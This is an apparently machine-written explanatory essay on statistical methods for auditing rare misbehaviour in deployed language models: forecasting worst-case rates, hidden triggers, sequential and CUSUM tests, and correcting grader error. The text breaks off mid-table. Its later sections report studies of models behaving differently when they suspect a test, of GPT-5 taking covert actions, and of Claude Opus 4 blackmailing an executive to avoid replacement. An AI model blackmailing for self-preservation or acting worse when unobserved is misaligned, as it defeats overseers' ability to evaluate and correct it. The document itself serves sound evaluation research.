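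They convert each query's rate p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line when ψ is high:

log(share above ψ) = aψ + b

The auditor fits the line to the ten highest scores and extends it. The worst of n queries should have roughly the score that a share 1/n of queries exceed. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the fitted line gives a rate p of one in a million for the worst of 100 queries and one in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000. The factor is two thirds, and the forecast is 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

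Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of up to 90,000, testing forecasts over up to three orders of magnitude. In one set of experiments, on instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Across all the sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

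Another set of experiments is closer to a propensity audit. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts and measured how likely the model was, with each prompt, to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Forecasts matter most when no tested prompt has made the bad answer more likely than not, and in those cases the errors were 14 points for the forecasts and 18 for the simpler method. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does in a realistic task.

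Most of the experiments read the probability of a particular output directly from the model, which takes little compute and can measure very small rates. An auditor who can only count responses needs many repeats, since ten responses can't distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from zero. In a smaller experiment that used counting, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each query, and 500 where the behaviour was especially rare. The forecasts still worked well, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. With 100 responses per query, the running example, an audit of 10,000 responses, would cover only 100 queries.

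The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Users may find new uses for a model, and attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail. The forecasts would also have to extend far beyond the tested range. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the research, mentions models processing billions of queries a day, which is at least 10,000 times the 90,000 in these experiments.

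For an auditor worried about hidden triggers, a more serious assumption is that the worst queries lie on the same smooth curve as the less bad ones. Queries containing a secret phrase that makes a harmless model dangerous would not lie on that curve. Queries without the phrase could all have tiny rates, and a line through the ten highest would not predict the high rates that the phrase triggers.

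### Contexts the audit never reaches

Suppose one context in 100,000 contains a trigger and the behaviour rate there is 50%. If the auditor draws 10,000 contexts and samples each once, the chance that any of them contains the trigger is 9.5%, and the chance of seeing the triggered behaviour is about 5%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 600,000 draws. If the total number of samples is fixed, sampling each context more than once lowers the chance of seeing the behaviour. With 1,000 contexts sampled ten times each, it falls to about 1%, although the behaviour would almost certainly appear if one of those contexts contained the trigger.

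*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that if a fraction ε of contexts contains the trigger, about 3/ε independent draws are enough to include it with 95% probability. This is the rule of three applied to contexts instead of occurrences. An audit that only counts a model's responses from the outside cannot rule out a trigger it never samples, however many responses it counts.

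A deployed model may encounter such a trigger quickly. With the same mix of contexts, ten million responses would include about 100 with the trigger, and about 50 of those would show the behaviour.

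## Auditing a deployed model over time

After release, the aggregate rate of a behaviour can change because the model changes or because its users do. An auditor who tracks only the aggregate rate can miss a change in the model or mistake a change in its users for one.

Suppose that, in the trigger case, the trigger's share of contexts falls from 10% to 5% within a month, while an update raises the behaviour rate in those contexts from 11% to 21%. The aggregate rate is still 0.05 × 21% + 0.95 × 1% = 2%. Suppose instead that the model stays the same and the trigger's share doubles from 10% to 20%. The aggregate rate rises to 3%, and an audit of 10,000 responses will almost certainly raise an alarm.

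### Holding the mix fixed

To separate the two kinds of change, the auditor measures the rate in each group of contexts and averages these rates with the same weights every time. Statisticians call this direct standardisation.

| Audit | Share with the trigger | Rate with the trigger | Total | Total at the original 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 11% | 2% | 2% |
| Model and mix both change | 5% | 21% | 2% | 3% |
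| Only the mix changes | 20% | 11% | 3% | 2% |

With 10,000 responses in each audit, the rise from 2% to 3% in the second row is about four standard errors. The size of the rise depends on the weights used, and at the new 5% share the update raised the total by only half a point, from 1.5% to 2%. The original weights suit a long series of audits, but the current weights better estimate the update's effect on today's users.

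Fixed weights, like stratified tests, correct only for recorded features. Running the same prompts through both versions of the model avoids this limitation. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares two models this way. For each context, a language model uses some of the prompts to propose a difference between them, and a test on the remaining prompts checks it.

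Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, met a similar problem when it evaluated GPT-5. Across all test environments, the model took fewer covert actions in runs where it said it was undergoing an alignment test. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* attributes this to differences between environments. Apollo found no consistent correlation within individual environments, so it stopped treating the overall correlation as clear evidence that awareness of testing made GPT-5 more honest.

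In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from GPT-5.2's traffic and from GPT-5.4's own. The model was the same in both cases, so any difference in rates came from the mix of contexts. If that difference had been the only source of error, the worst forecast among 20 categories of misbehaviour would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

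### Weighting benchmarks by real use

Weights also affect how to interpret a safety benchmark. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on binary outcomes such as pass or fail. They suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Their example combines Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on one benchmark with the prevalence of each kind of request in WildChat, a public collection of conversations.

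| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Harmful requests not refused, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last column follows from the formula. The paper's own figures, equivalent to 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, don't match its inputs and put the two categories in the wrong order.

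On the benchmark, the model failed about seven times as often on sexual content as on self-harm, but after weighting, the ratio is about 800 to 1. The calculation assumes that users' requests are as hard to refuse correctly as the benchmark's. It also ignores severity, and one bad answer about self-harm may do more damage than many about sex.

### Looking more than once

An auditor of a deployed model will want to test the data as they arrive, but each look adds another chance of a false alarm. With an ordinary test at the 5% level and equally spaced looks at a growing sample, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five looks and 19% after ten. Five independent tests would give 23%; the chance is lower here because the looks share much of their data. If the auditor keeps looking indefinitely, the chance of a false alarm approaches 100%.

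An auditor who fixes the number of looks in advance can use a stricter significance level for each one, about 1.6% for five looks or 1.1% for ten. These levels no longer work if the auditor later adds more looks. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes the alternative, an "anytime-valid" test, whose false-alarm rate stays within the chosen limit no matter when the auditor stops.

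### Betting against the expected rate

One way to build such a test is to track the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets before seeing each graded response, at odds that would be fair if the null hypothesis were true. The auditor raises an alarm if the wealth ever reaches 1/α, where α is the significance level, so the threshold is 20 for a 5% level.

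Suppose the null hypothesis is a rate of 2% and the gambler bets that the rate is 3%. If a response shows the behaviour, the wealth is multiplied by 3/2 = 1.5. If not, it is multiplied by 97/98, a loss of about 1%. When the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is

0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × (97/98) = 1

so the gambler makes no profit on average. Now imagine many audits of such a model, each stopping if the wealth reaches 20. The average wealth is still at most 1, and wealth can't be negative, so no more than one audit in 20 can have reached 20. This result, Ville's inequality, holds however often the auditor looks.

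If the true rate is 3%, the wealth reaches 20 after about 1,400 responses on average. An ordinary one-sided test needs roughly the same number for 80% power, while the betting test needs about 2,000 because its stopping time varies so much. The betting test has the advantage when the true rate is higher than expected. At 6%, it stops after a little over 200 responses on average.

A badly chosen bet reduces power without causing false alarms. If the true rate is 2.2%, a gambler who bets on 3% tends to lose money. The auditor can divide the initial wealth among several bets, or use past responses to choose the next one.

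The guarantee requires the bet to be fair given everything that has already happened. In the carry-over case, the rate after an occurrence is 21.6%, so the next bet is far too favourable. Betting on every turn could raise the false-alarm rate above 10% even though the aggregate rate is 2%. The auditor could avoid this by betting once per conversation, on a random turn.

### A test for behavioural shift

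In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) say they were the first to apply a sequential test to changes in a language model's behaviour. The auditor needs only query access to the original and current models, and a function that scores each response between 0 and 1.

At each step, both models answer the same prompt. If the original model's answer scores b and the current model's scores b′, the wealth is multiplied by

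(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

Here φ is a small neural network trained to make the wealth grow as fast as possible. It is trained only on earlier scores, which keeps the bet fair. Its output stays strictly between −½ and ½, so the wealth can't become negative. The auditor raises an alarm if the wealth has reached 1/α, and otherwise retrains the network and continues with the next prompt.

The tolerance ε lets the auditor ignore small changes. Richter and colleagues measure the distance between two models as the largest average difference in φ that any allowed network could produce. If this distance is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which is never more than 1. With ε = 0, the null hypothesis is that the two models have the same distribution of scores.

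To test the method, the researchers removed the safety training from three small models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, and saved ten stages of the process for each. A classifier scored the toxicity of the responses. Within 2,000 prompts, the test detected a change in almost 80% of runs even at the stages closest to the original model. It needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes.

When both sets of responses came from the same model, the false-alarm rate was 4.2% for Llama and zero for Gemma and Mistral. Repeating an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every batch of 25 gave 8.3% for Llama and Gemma and zero for Mistral. But each model had only 24 runs, so the difference is between one false alarm and four across all three models. These results support the case against repeated testing less strongly than the general argument does.

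The tolerance experiments show that the test's detection rate depends heavily on ε. Richter and colleagues trained Llama on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity and found that toxicity rose. With ε set to the effect of changing the sampling settings (0.0038), the test detected all five changes in every run. It detected them less often as ε approached the true distance.

In another experiment, the tolerance ε was set to the effect of adding worked examples to a translation prompt. The test distinguished Llama 3 8B from a better translator of the same size in nearly all runs after 100 prompts. With larger models, it detected no difference in 600 prompts. Adding examples had raised the large Llama's translation score from 0.079 to 0.121, almost as high as the other model's 0.123, so the tolerance covered the difference between the two models.

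Audits of rare behaviour will usually need more than the few hundred prompts that sufficed in many of these experiments. With yes-or-no grades, a pair of responses changes the wealth only if the grades differ. To detect a rise from 2% to 3%, even the best bet would need an average of about 3,000 prompts (6,000 responses). Using the same prompts for both models removes the effect of a changing mix of users. But the test compares scores across all prompts, so it would miss a rise in one context if a fall in another offset it. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors.

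### Choosing what to grade and when to stop

Much of the work since then has focused on reducing the number of graded responses. *CELEUS* (2026) combines a betting test with a preference for samples likely to be informative. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) goes further and lets the auditor change the sampling and the groups under study as the audit proceeds, as people do when they hunt for failures. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* uses an AI judge to pick the prompts for people to label, then decides whether an update improved accuracy, worsened it or left it within a tolerance.

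An audit can instead stop when its estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, an AISI program that fits a hierarchical Bayesian model during an evaluation. By default, it stops the evaluation when the 97% credible interval (the range that contains the true rate with 97% probability, according to the fitted model) is narrower than five percentage points. It can also stop when further sampling barely narrows the interval.

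In nine trials of about 2,000 planned responses each, optstop would have saved 57% to 97% of the responses. Its scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 points on average.

The default precision is too coarse for rare behaviour. At a rate of 2%, about 150 independent responses would give an interval five points wide, too wide to distinguish 2% from 4%. An interval one point wide would require about 3,700 responses. As a safeguard for rare events, the program multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit, but only when the estimated rate is below 1%.

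Pilditch notes that the rule controls the interval's width but not how often the interval contains the true value. In one set of simulations, intervals with a nominal 94% probability contained the true value only about 80% of the time. The method also assumes that the model doesn't change during the evaluation. It seems useful for measuring one version of a model efficiently, but it does not replace an alarm with a guaranteed false-alarm rate.

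### A change at an unknown date

The betting test is slow to detect a change that follows a long period of normal behaviour. Over 10,000 responses at the expected rate of 2%, a gambler who bets on 3% typically loses almost everything. If the rate then rises to 3%, the gambler needs about another 10,000 responses to recover the losses and reach 20 times the starting stake.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this by limiting the losses. It adds up the logarithms of the multipliers and resets the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative. In the notation of *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the sum after response i is

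Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + Zᵢ)

When testing a rate of 3% against 2%, the score Z is +0.405 if the response shows the behaviour and −0.010 if it doesn't. The auditor raises an alarm when the running total S reaches a threshold h. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a paper on radio signals, explains that resetting S lets evidence from after the change accumulate afresh.

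A chart that runs forever will eventually give a false alarm, so the auditor chooses an acceptable false alarm rate. With h = 5.2, false alarms occur about once in 100,000 responses, and the chart detects a rise to 3% after nearly 2,000 responses on average. Raising h by 2.3 makes false alarms ten times rarer and adds about 1,000 responses to the average detection delay.

The false-alarm rate is very sensitive to errors in the assumed normal rate. If the normal rate were 2.5% instead of 2%, the same chart would give a false alarm about every 6,000 responses. A baseline can be hard to establish when quality drifts within a conversation. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the decline began at the first turn, so there was no stable period to use as a reference. A CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini detected only 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama 3 70B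 and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

A chart of the total rate also can't distinguish a change in the model from a change in the mix of contexts. If the trigger's share doubles to 20%, the total rises to 3% and the chart raises an alarm, as it would after a bad update. If the share halves while the triggered rate rises to 21%, the total stays at 2% and the chart raises no more alarms than before. *Trivium* (2026) states more generally that CUSUM's guarantees apply only if the change affects the charted statistic.

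Separate charts for contexts with and without the trigger would solve the second problem. If the chart for triggered contexts gave a false alarm about once in 10,000 triggered responses, it would detect a rise from 11% to 21% after about 120 triggered responses, or 2,300 responses in all at the new 5% share. But if only the mix of contexts changed, neither chart would signal a change, even if users were encountering more misbehaviour. An auditor therefore needs to track each context's share of responses as well as its misbehaviour rate.

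### Published rates from real use

OpenAI has published several estimates of how its models behave in real use. In the report on GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used the kinds of conversation that people had with GPT-5.2 Thinking to estimate that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. The GPT-5.5 report includes similar estimates, along with results on deliberately difficult prompts. On those prompts, the four models compared gave acceptable answers to between 71% and 82% of the harassment requests. The difficult prompts are useful for comparing models, but as OpenAI says, their error rates don't represent average traffic.

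Forecasts from the simulated deployments can be compared with what happened after release. The largest error among the 20 categories was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a search tool superficially as a calculator. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The error came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments.

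On comparable categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for the difficult prompts. Overall, however, it was no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. An auditor would mainly want advance warning of large changes, so the method still seems worthwhile.

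OpenAI has also reported that, in ChatGPT traffic with web browsing available, 4.8% of responses from GPT-5 Thinking contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 22.0% from the older o3. These rates measure factual error rather than deliberate deception, and OpenAI chose both the traffic and the grading method.

### The limits of production data

A log usually contains one response to each context, so an auditor can't use it alone for tests that need several responses to the same context. A developer can sample new responses to the saved history, but the files, websites and other resources that the model's tools relied on may have changed. The logs may also exclude much of a model's use. OpenAI's study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, but only from users who had allowed such use of their data. It left out temporary chats, business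 customers, software that calls the models directly, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

Outside auditors rarely have access to production logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried WildChat as a substitute in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They had five OpenAI models continue about 100,000 of its conversations and compared the results with rates in real traffic. By the rule of three, a sample of that size can reveal behaviours that occur at rates as low as about 0.003%.

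The estimates were wrong by a factor of about three on average. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools. WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work, because it dates from 2023 and 2024 and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user turns. Outside auditors also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, though the effect was much larger for concealed uncertainty. Sheahan and Carroll work at OpenAI, and only someone with its private data could check their comparison.

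Even an auditor with full access can't grade every response, and may use a classifier to choose which ones to examine. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 responses (2%) show the behaviour, and the classifier flags 3,000 responses, including 1,400 of these. The auditor grades all the flagged responses and a random 7,000 of the other 97,000, and finds about 1,443 cases. Dividing by the 10,000 graded responses would give a rate of 14.4%, while dividing only the 1,400 flagged cases by all 100,000 responses would give 1.4%.

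The correct estimate weights each graded response by one over its probability of selection. Flagged responses have a weight of 1, and unflagged responses have a weight of 97,000/7,000, or about 13.9. The 43 or so cases found among the unflagged responses then count as 600, and the estimated rate is 2%. The standard error is about 0.09 percentage points, compared with 0.13 for a simple random sample of 10,000. Screening therefore improves the estimate as long as the auditor reweights.

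Very small selection probabilities can let a single case dominate the estimate, and they also weaken betting tests. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that bets must be smaller when some questions are very unlikely to be selected, since a heavily weighted result could otherwise make the wealth negative. If the auditor grades only flagged responses, unflagged responses have no chance of selection, and no weighting can recover the 600 cases that the classifier missed.

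## Errors from graders and from test settings

Every calculation so far has treated the grades as correct. If the grader makes mistakes, or the model behaves differently in a test than in ordinary use, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the resulting bias.

### How grading errors change a rate

A grader's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a response that really shows the behaviour. Its specificity is the probability that it passes a response that doesn't. If the true rate is p, the grader flags a share of responses equal to

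sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

If the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, a true rate of 2% is measured as about 2.8% (0.9 × 2% + 0.01 × 98%). In the running audit of 10,000 responses, the grader would flag about 278, of which 98 would be false positives. The test on the total raises an alarm at 228 flagged responses, so it would raise one in more than 99% of audits even though the model's true rate is the expected 2%.

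For rare behaviour, specificity matters much more than sensitivity. Lowering sensitivity from 90% to 80% would change the flagged share by 0.2 percentage points, whereas lowering specificity from 99% to 98% would change it by almost one point.

Grading errors also reduce power. For example, they can make true rates of 1% and 3% appear as 1.9% and 3.7%. The difference shrinks slightly and false alarms add noise to both groups, so detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 1,340 responses per group instead of 770.

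Graders built from different models make different mistakes. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, three of the language models used as judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses. One of them, Fanar, made 14 or 20 misses for every false alarm, depending on the prompt, and about 5 when the prompt included examples. Another judge made more false alarms than misses. One judge's safety filter often blocked it from grading misaligned responses, and an auditor who dropped those responses would underestimate the rate of misalignment.

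Low sensitivity is most dangerous when the grader finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction-handling agents that caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns and flagged nothing on one dataset. With a known sensitivity of 20%, a clean run of 10,000 responses would give an upper bound of 0.15% on the true rate, five times the 0.03% bound for a grader with perfect sensitivity. If the sensitivity is unknown, an auditor can't calculate a bound from the clean run.

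### Errors that depend on the context

A grader's error rate can create an apparent shift in behaviour if it varies with the context, whereas a constant error rate distorts every context in a similar way. Suppose the true rate is 2% at every turn of the 500 conversations, but the grader's specificity falls from 99% in the first ten turns to 98% in the last ten, perhaps because there is more text to misread. The flagged share then rises from 2.8% to 3.8%, and a comparison of the two halves falsely detects a shift in about 79% of audits. With 5,000 conversations, it would almost always do so.

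A drop in the grader's sensitivity can hide a real shift. In the drift case, the true rate rises from 1% to 3%. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 30% at the same point, the flagged share would be 1.9% in both halves.

A fall of that size is plausible. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an analysis of AgentRewardBench, in which both experts and automatic judges graded web-browsing agents. Three automatic judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. The judges were assessing task success, not misbehaviour. Ameur and colleagues didn't rerun the analysis, and they caution that length may not be the only cause.

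Grading errors can also look like a hidden trigger. Suppose a model shows the behaviour 2% of the time in every context, and an auditor samples 1,000 contexts ten times each. The grader's specificity is 99% on average, but all its false alarms come from one context in twenty, where it wrongly flags a fifth of the clean responses. The auditor should then expect about 117 pairs of flagged responses from the same context, compared with 35 if the false alarms were spread evenly. The test would reject a single rate, and the auditor would mistake the grader's errors for a trigger in the model.

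Asking the grader several times and taking a majority vote doesn't reliably help. If its verdicts on the same response are independent, a majority vote of three raises a sensitivity of 90% to 97% but lowers one of 30% to 22%, so the difference in sensitivity between contexts grows. Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. In the analysis cited by Ameur and colleagues, the judges' errors tended to coincide, including those of two judges built on the same underlying model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, similarly criticises Anthropic's evaluation because most of the evaluators came from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

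### Correcting the rate with human labels

If the auditor knows the grader's error rates, the correction is simple. Solving the equation for p gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it for a failure rate:

p = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

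The false-positive rate is 1 − specificity. In the running example, the corrected rate is (2.78% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 2%. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses.

In practice, the auditor has to estimate both error rates from responses that people have also graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

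[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)²·s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + p²·s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / J²

Here f is the fraction of the n responses that the grader flagged. The specificity s₀ is estimated from m₀ responses that people labelled clean, and the sensitivity s₁ from m₁ responses that they labelled as showing the behaviour.

If people have labelled 1,000 clean responses and 100 that show the behaviour, the standard error of the corrected rate is 0.40 percentage points, compared with 0.14 for a perfect grader. Three quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about the grader's specificity. Having the model grade 100,000 responses instead of 10,000 would reduce the standard error only to 0.36, so the auditor should spend any extra money on human labels. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labels, the best split is about eleven clean responses for each one that shows the behaviour.

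Too few labels can make the correction for grader error useless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one catalogue rested on three labels, and three of that catalogue's four corrected rates came out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 94 labels for specificity, with three false positives, a rate of 3.2%. The 95% interval runs from under 1% to about 9%, which would be too wide to be useful for a behaviour that occurs 2% of the time.

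An auditor with human labels could also ignore the grader and use the labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. For every judge, the human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than the corrected grades.

Prediction-powered inference uses the labels and the grades together. The auditor starts with the rate that people found in the labelled sample and adjusts it by

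λ × (flagged share in the audit − flagged share in the labelled sample)

A version called PPI++ sets λ to minimise the variance. If the grader is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. The table compares the standard errors in the running example, in percentage points, when people label a random sample of responses in addition to the 10,000 that the model grades.

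| Method | 1,000 human labels | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| PPI++ | 0.31 | 0.16 |

PPI++ is the most precise here, but it needs a labelled sample that resembles the audit. Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works if misbehaviour is much more common in the labelled set than in the audit, provided the grader's error rates are the same in both. Most versions of prediction-powered inference also assume that earlier results didn't influence which items were labelled, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

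### When the correction makes things worse

Correcting with the wrong error rates can enlarge a false shift. In the example where specificity falls in later turns, an auditor who assumed 99% specificity throughout would correct the rates in the two halves to 2.0% and 3.1%. Because the correction divides the observed difference by J, the false difference would grow from 0.98 to 1.10 percentage points.

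Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case when comparing Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. For one judge, J was about 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. That judge's raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

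Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. An auditor comparing contexts should do the same for each context. A small difference in J doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe to use. On mathematics questions, the two values of J did not differ significantly and the models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

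The auditor could estimate separate error rates for each kind of context, but this soon takes too many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided agents' runs into 48 groups by length, task and use of tools. With 600 labels, only 21% of the runs they wanted to grade fell in groups with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures; with 4,800 labels, 80% did.

Their preferred method is a random human audit. A statistical model predicts each response's true label from the grader's verdict and features such as length. People then check a random subset of the responses, and the auditor uses the prediction errors found there, weighted by selection probability as before, to correct the average prediction. Because the auditor controls the selection, the estimate stays unbiased even if the grader's errors vary with length or the predictions are poor. In a partly simulated comparison of four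 agents, the standard correction was off by up to 24.5 points, even with exact average error rates. It never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. The random audit kept the bias below 0.3 points.

Having people label a sample of the responses seems the best default for a propensity audit, though it is less efficient when the behaviour is rare. Checking 12% of 10,000 responses would mean labelling 1,200 by hand, and only about 24 of those would show the behaviour.

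### The test as a context

Even with perfect grading, an audit measures the behaviour rate only in the test setting. The setting is part of the context, and many models can recognise it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six open-weight models. For all six, the best classifier ranked a random test prompt above a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time.

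Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail more often when it said its situation was real than when it said it was being evaluated. The model played an email assistant that learned it would be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It also read a notice saying that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment and should first consider which. In 500 samples, it said the situation was real 21.4% of the time and an evaluation 64.8% of the time, and gave no answer in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the samples it called real and 6.5% of those it called evaluations.

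The difference is about ten standard errors, so it isn't due to chance. But the model's own statements determined which group each response fell into, so the groups may differ in other ways. Suppose that in 30% of responses, the model's reasoning focuses on the threat of replacement. These responses have a 60% chance of blackmail and, independently, a 60% chance of calling the situation real. In the other responses, the chances are 4% and 5% respectively. The blackmail rate would then be 51% among responses that called the situation real and 13% among the rest, even though the stated belief had no effect on blackmail. As Anthropic notes, a model's written reasoning may also misrepresent the process that produced its answer.

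Anthropic did control whether the model received the notice, so comparing results with and without it gives better evidence of cause. Without the notice, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% of samples when it faced only replacement, and in 96% when its goal also conflicted with the company's. With the notice, the overall rate must have been between 16% and 30%, depending on the responses that gave no answer. If nothing else in the scenario changed, the notice reduced blackmail by more than half. It might have done so by making the model suspect a test or deliberate for longer.

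A model's belief about whether it is being evaluated is harder to control than its prompt. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, models whose system prompt said they were deployed still put the probability that they were being evaluated at 15% to 55%. An experiment that varies the prompt therefore measures the effect of the prompt, which may be much smaller than the effect of the belief. If a prompt changes the belief in only three responses out of ten, a belief effect of ten percentage points appears as a prompt effect of three, and detecting it takes about eleven times as many responses.

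Researchers can also intervene on a model's internal activity. Anthropic suppressed representations of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, according to the system card (the developer's safety report) quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Some forms of misbehaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful system prompts, and the effects on other evaluations were limited. This method is closer to an experiment than sorting responses by what they say. But the system card suggests that wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse, in which case the suppression may have removed a safeguard that would also operate in real use. A review in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites stronger results from tests for scheming, in which explicit reasoning about being evaluated reduced covert actions and removing that reasoning increased them.

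Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail tests and similar scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it was being tested and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real situations, according to a passage quoted by Simon Willison. For the later Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness but only modest effects on behaviour.

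Keeping only the responses that don't mention a test is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness of being tested, according to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, which describes choosing case studies this way. The filter also selects responses by something the model did, so the remaining ones may be unusual in other ways.

### What a larger sample cannot fix

Suppose a model recognises 80% of an audit's contexts as tests. It shows the behaviour at a rate of 0.5% in those contexts and 8% in the others, so the audit's overall rate is 2%. In deployment, the model mistakes only 5% of contexts for tests, so the rate there is 0.05 × 0.5% + 0.95 × 8%, or 7.6%.

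| Independent responses in the audit | 95% interval for the test rate | Deployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.7% to 2.3% | 7.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.97% to 2.03% | 7.6% |

Taking more samples narrows the interval around the test rate but does not reduce the 5.6-point gap. An auditor who knew which contexts the model had recognised as tests could reweight them, as with a changing mix of users. But the model's statements do not reliably show which contexts it recognised, and the reweighted rate would be correct only if the unrecognised contexts resembled real use in every other respect.

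Tests can also overstate the deployment rate. Anthropic wrote the blackmail scenario so that harm seemed to be the only way for the model to achieve its goals, and revised the prompts until Claude models misbehaved more often. Models rarely face such a stark choice in ordinary work. A model might also misbehave in a test because that seems to be what the researchers want. A test rate is therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit on the deployment rate.

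### Evaluations built from real use

The most direct way to reduce errors from test settings is to build the test from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read records of that model's work and judged whether each came from an evaluation. The table also shows how often the model's own reasoning showed that it was aware of an alignment test.

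| Source | Judged to be an evaluation | Reasoning revealed awareness |
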